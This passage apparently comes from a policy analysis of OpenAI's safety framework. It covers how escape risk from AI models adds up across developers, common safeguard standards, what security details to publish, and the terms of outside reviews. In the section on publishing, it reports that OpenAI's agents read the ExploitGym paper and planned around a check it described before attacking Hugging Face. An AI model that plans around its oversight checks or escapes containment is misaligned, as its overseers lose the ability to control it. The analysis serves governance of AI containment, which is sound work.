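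The condition on overall risk has different consequences for theft and containment. If a thief wants any model of a certain ability and one company leaves its weights almost unprotected, strict security at a second company may not prevent much harm, because the thief will steal from the first. The risk of escape, however, adds up across developers. If a careless developer has a 5% chance of a severe escape in a year and a careful one has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one escape is about 6%. If the careful developer relaxes its containment until its own chance is 4%, the total rises to almost 9%. OpenAI could therefore hardly use a rival's poor containment to justify weakening its own.

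The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards. But both could weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of a third company that had almost none, so the least careful developer would determine how protective the others had to be.

OpenAI would have trouble meeting the standard of proof because companies keep most of their security secret. OpenAI says it doesn't know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If that is true, it usually couldn't confirm that a rival's protection was worse. The clause is therefore less dangerous than it looks, provided OpenAI applies it strictly. The planned rewrite of the framework could reduce the danger further by excluding containment from the clause.

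Common standards deal with the same problem without lowering anyone's protection. If every developer must show adequate safeguards before crossing a capability threshold, a careful company no longer falls behind its competitors by doing so. OpenAI now supports such a rule, but Infocom points out that OpenAI's November proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. The perplexity scores OpenAI wants to use come from its own code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist says they are hard to compare between laboratories. A cyber test that one independent body ran on every company's models would be more useful for setting security requirements.

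### What a developer should publish

Outsiders need some details to check a developer's security promises, but an attacker could use many of the same details. A network map, a list of unpatched flaws or the names of staff who can open checkpoint storage would help an attacker far more than it would help the public.

A developer should assume that anything it publishes about a sandbox will also reach the agents inside it. OpenAI's agents had read the ExploitGym paper before they attacked Hugging Face, and they planned around a check the paper described. A model could likewise learn about its own containment from a blog post, either on the live web or in its training data.

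Secrecy also hides weak security. A good control should still work when the attacker knows it exists. For example, a thief gains little from learning that a company limits outgoing traffic if the limit works. The company could safely publish the class of attacker it wants to stop, how many people can access the weights, how long staff take to halt a run, and whether an outside team got past its defenses. It could disclose its exact settings and any unfixed weaknesses only to assessors, and describe the weaknesses publicly in general terms after fixing them.

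Too much of the METR and Redwood review stayed private. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They accepted these terms for a pilot and said they expected more openness in future.

Apollo has obtained better terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can use what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A reader might then learn that Apollo couldn't establish whether a safeguard worked, without learning how to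 defeat it.
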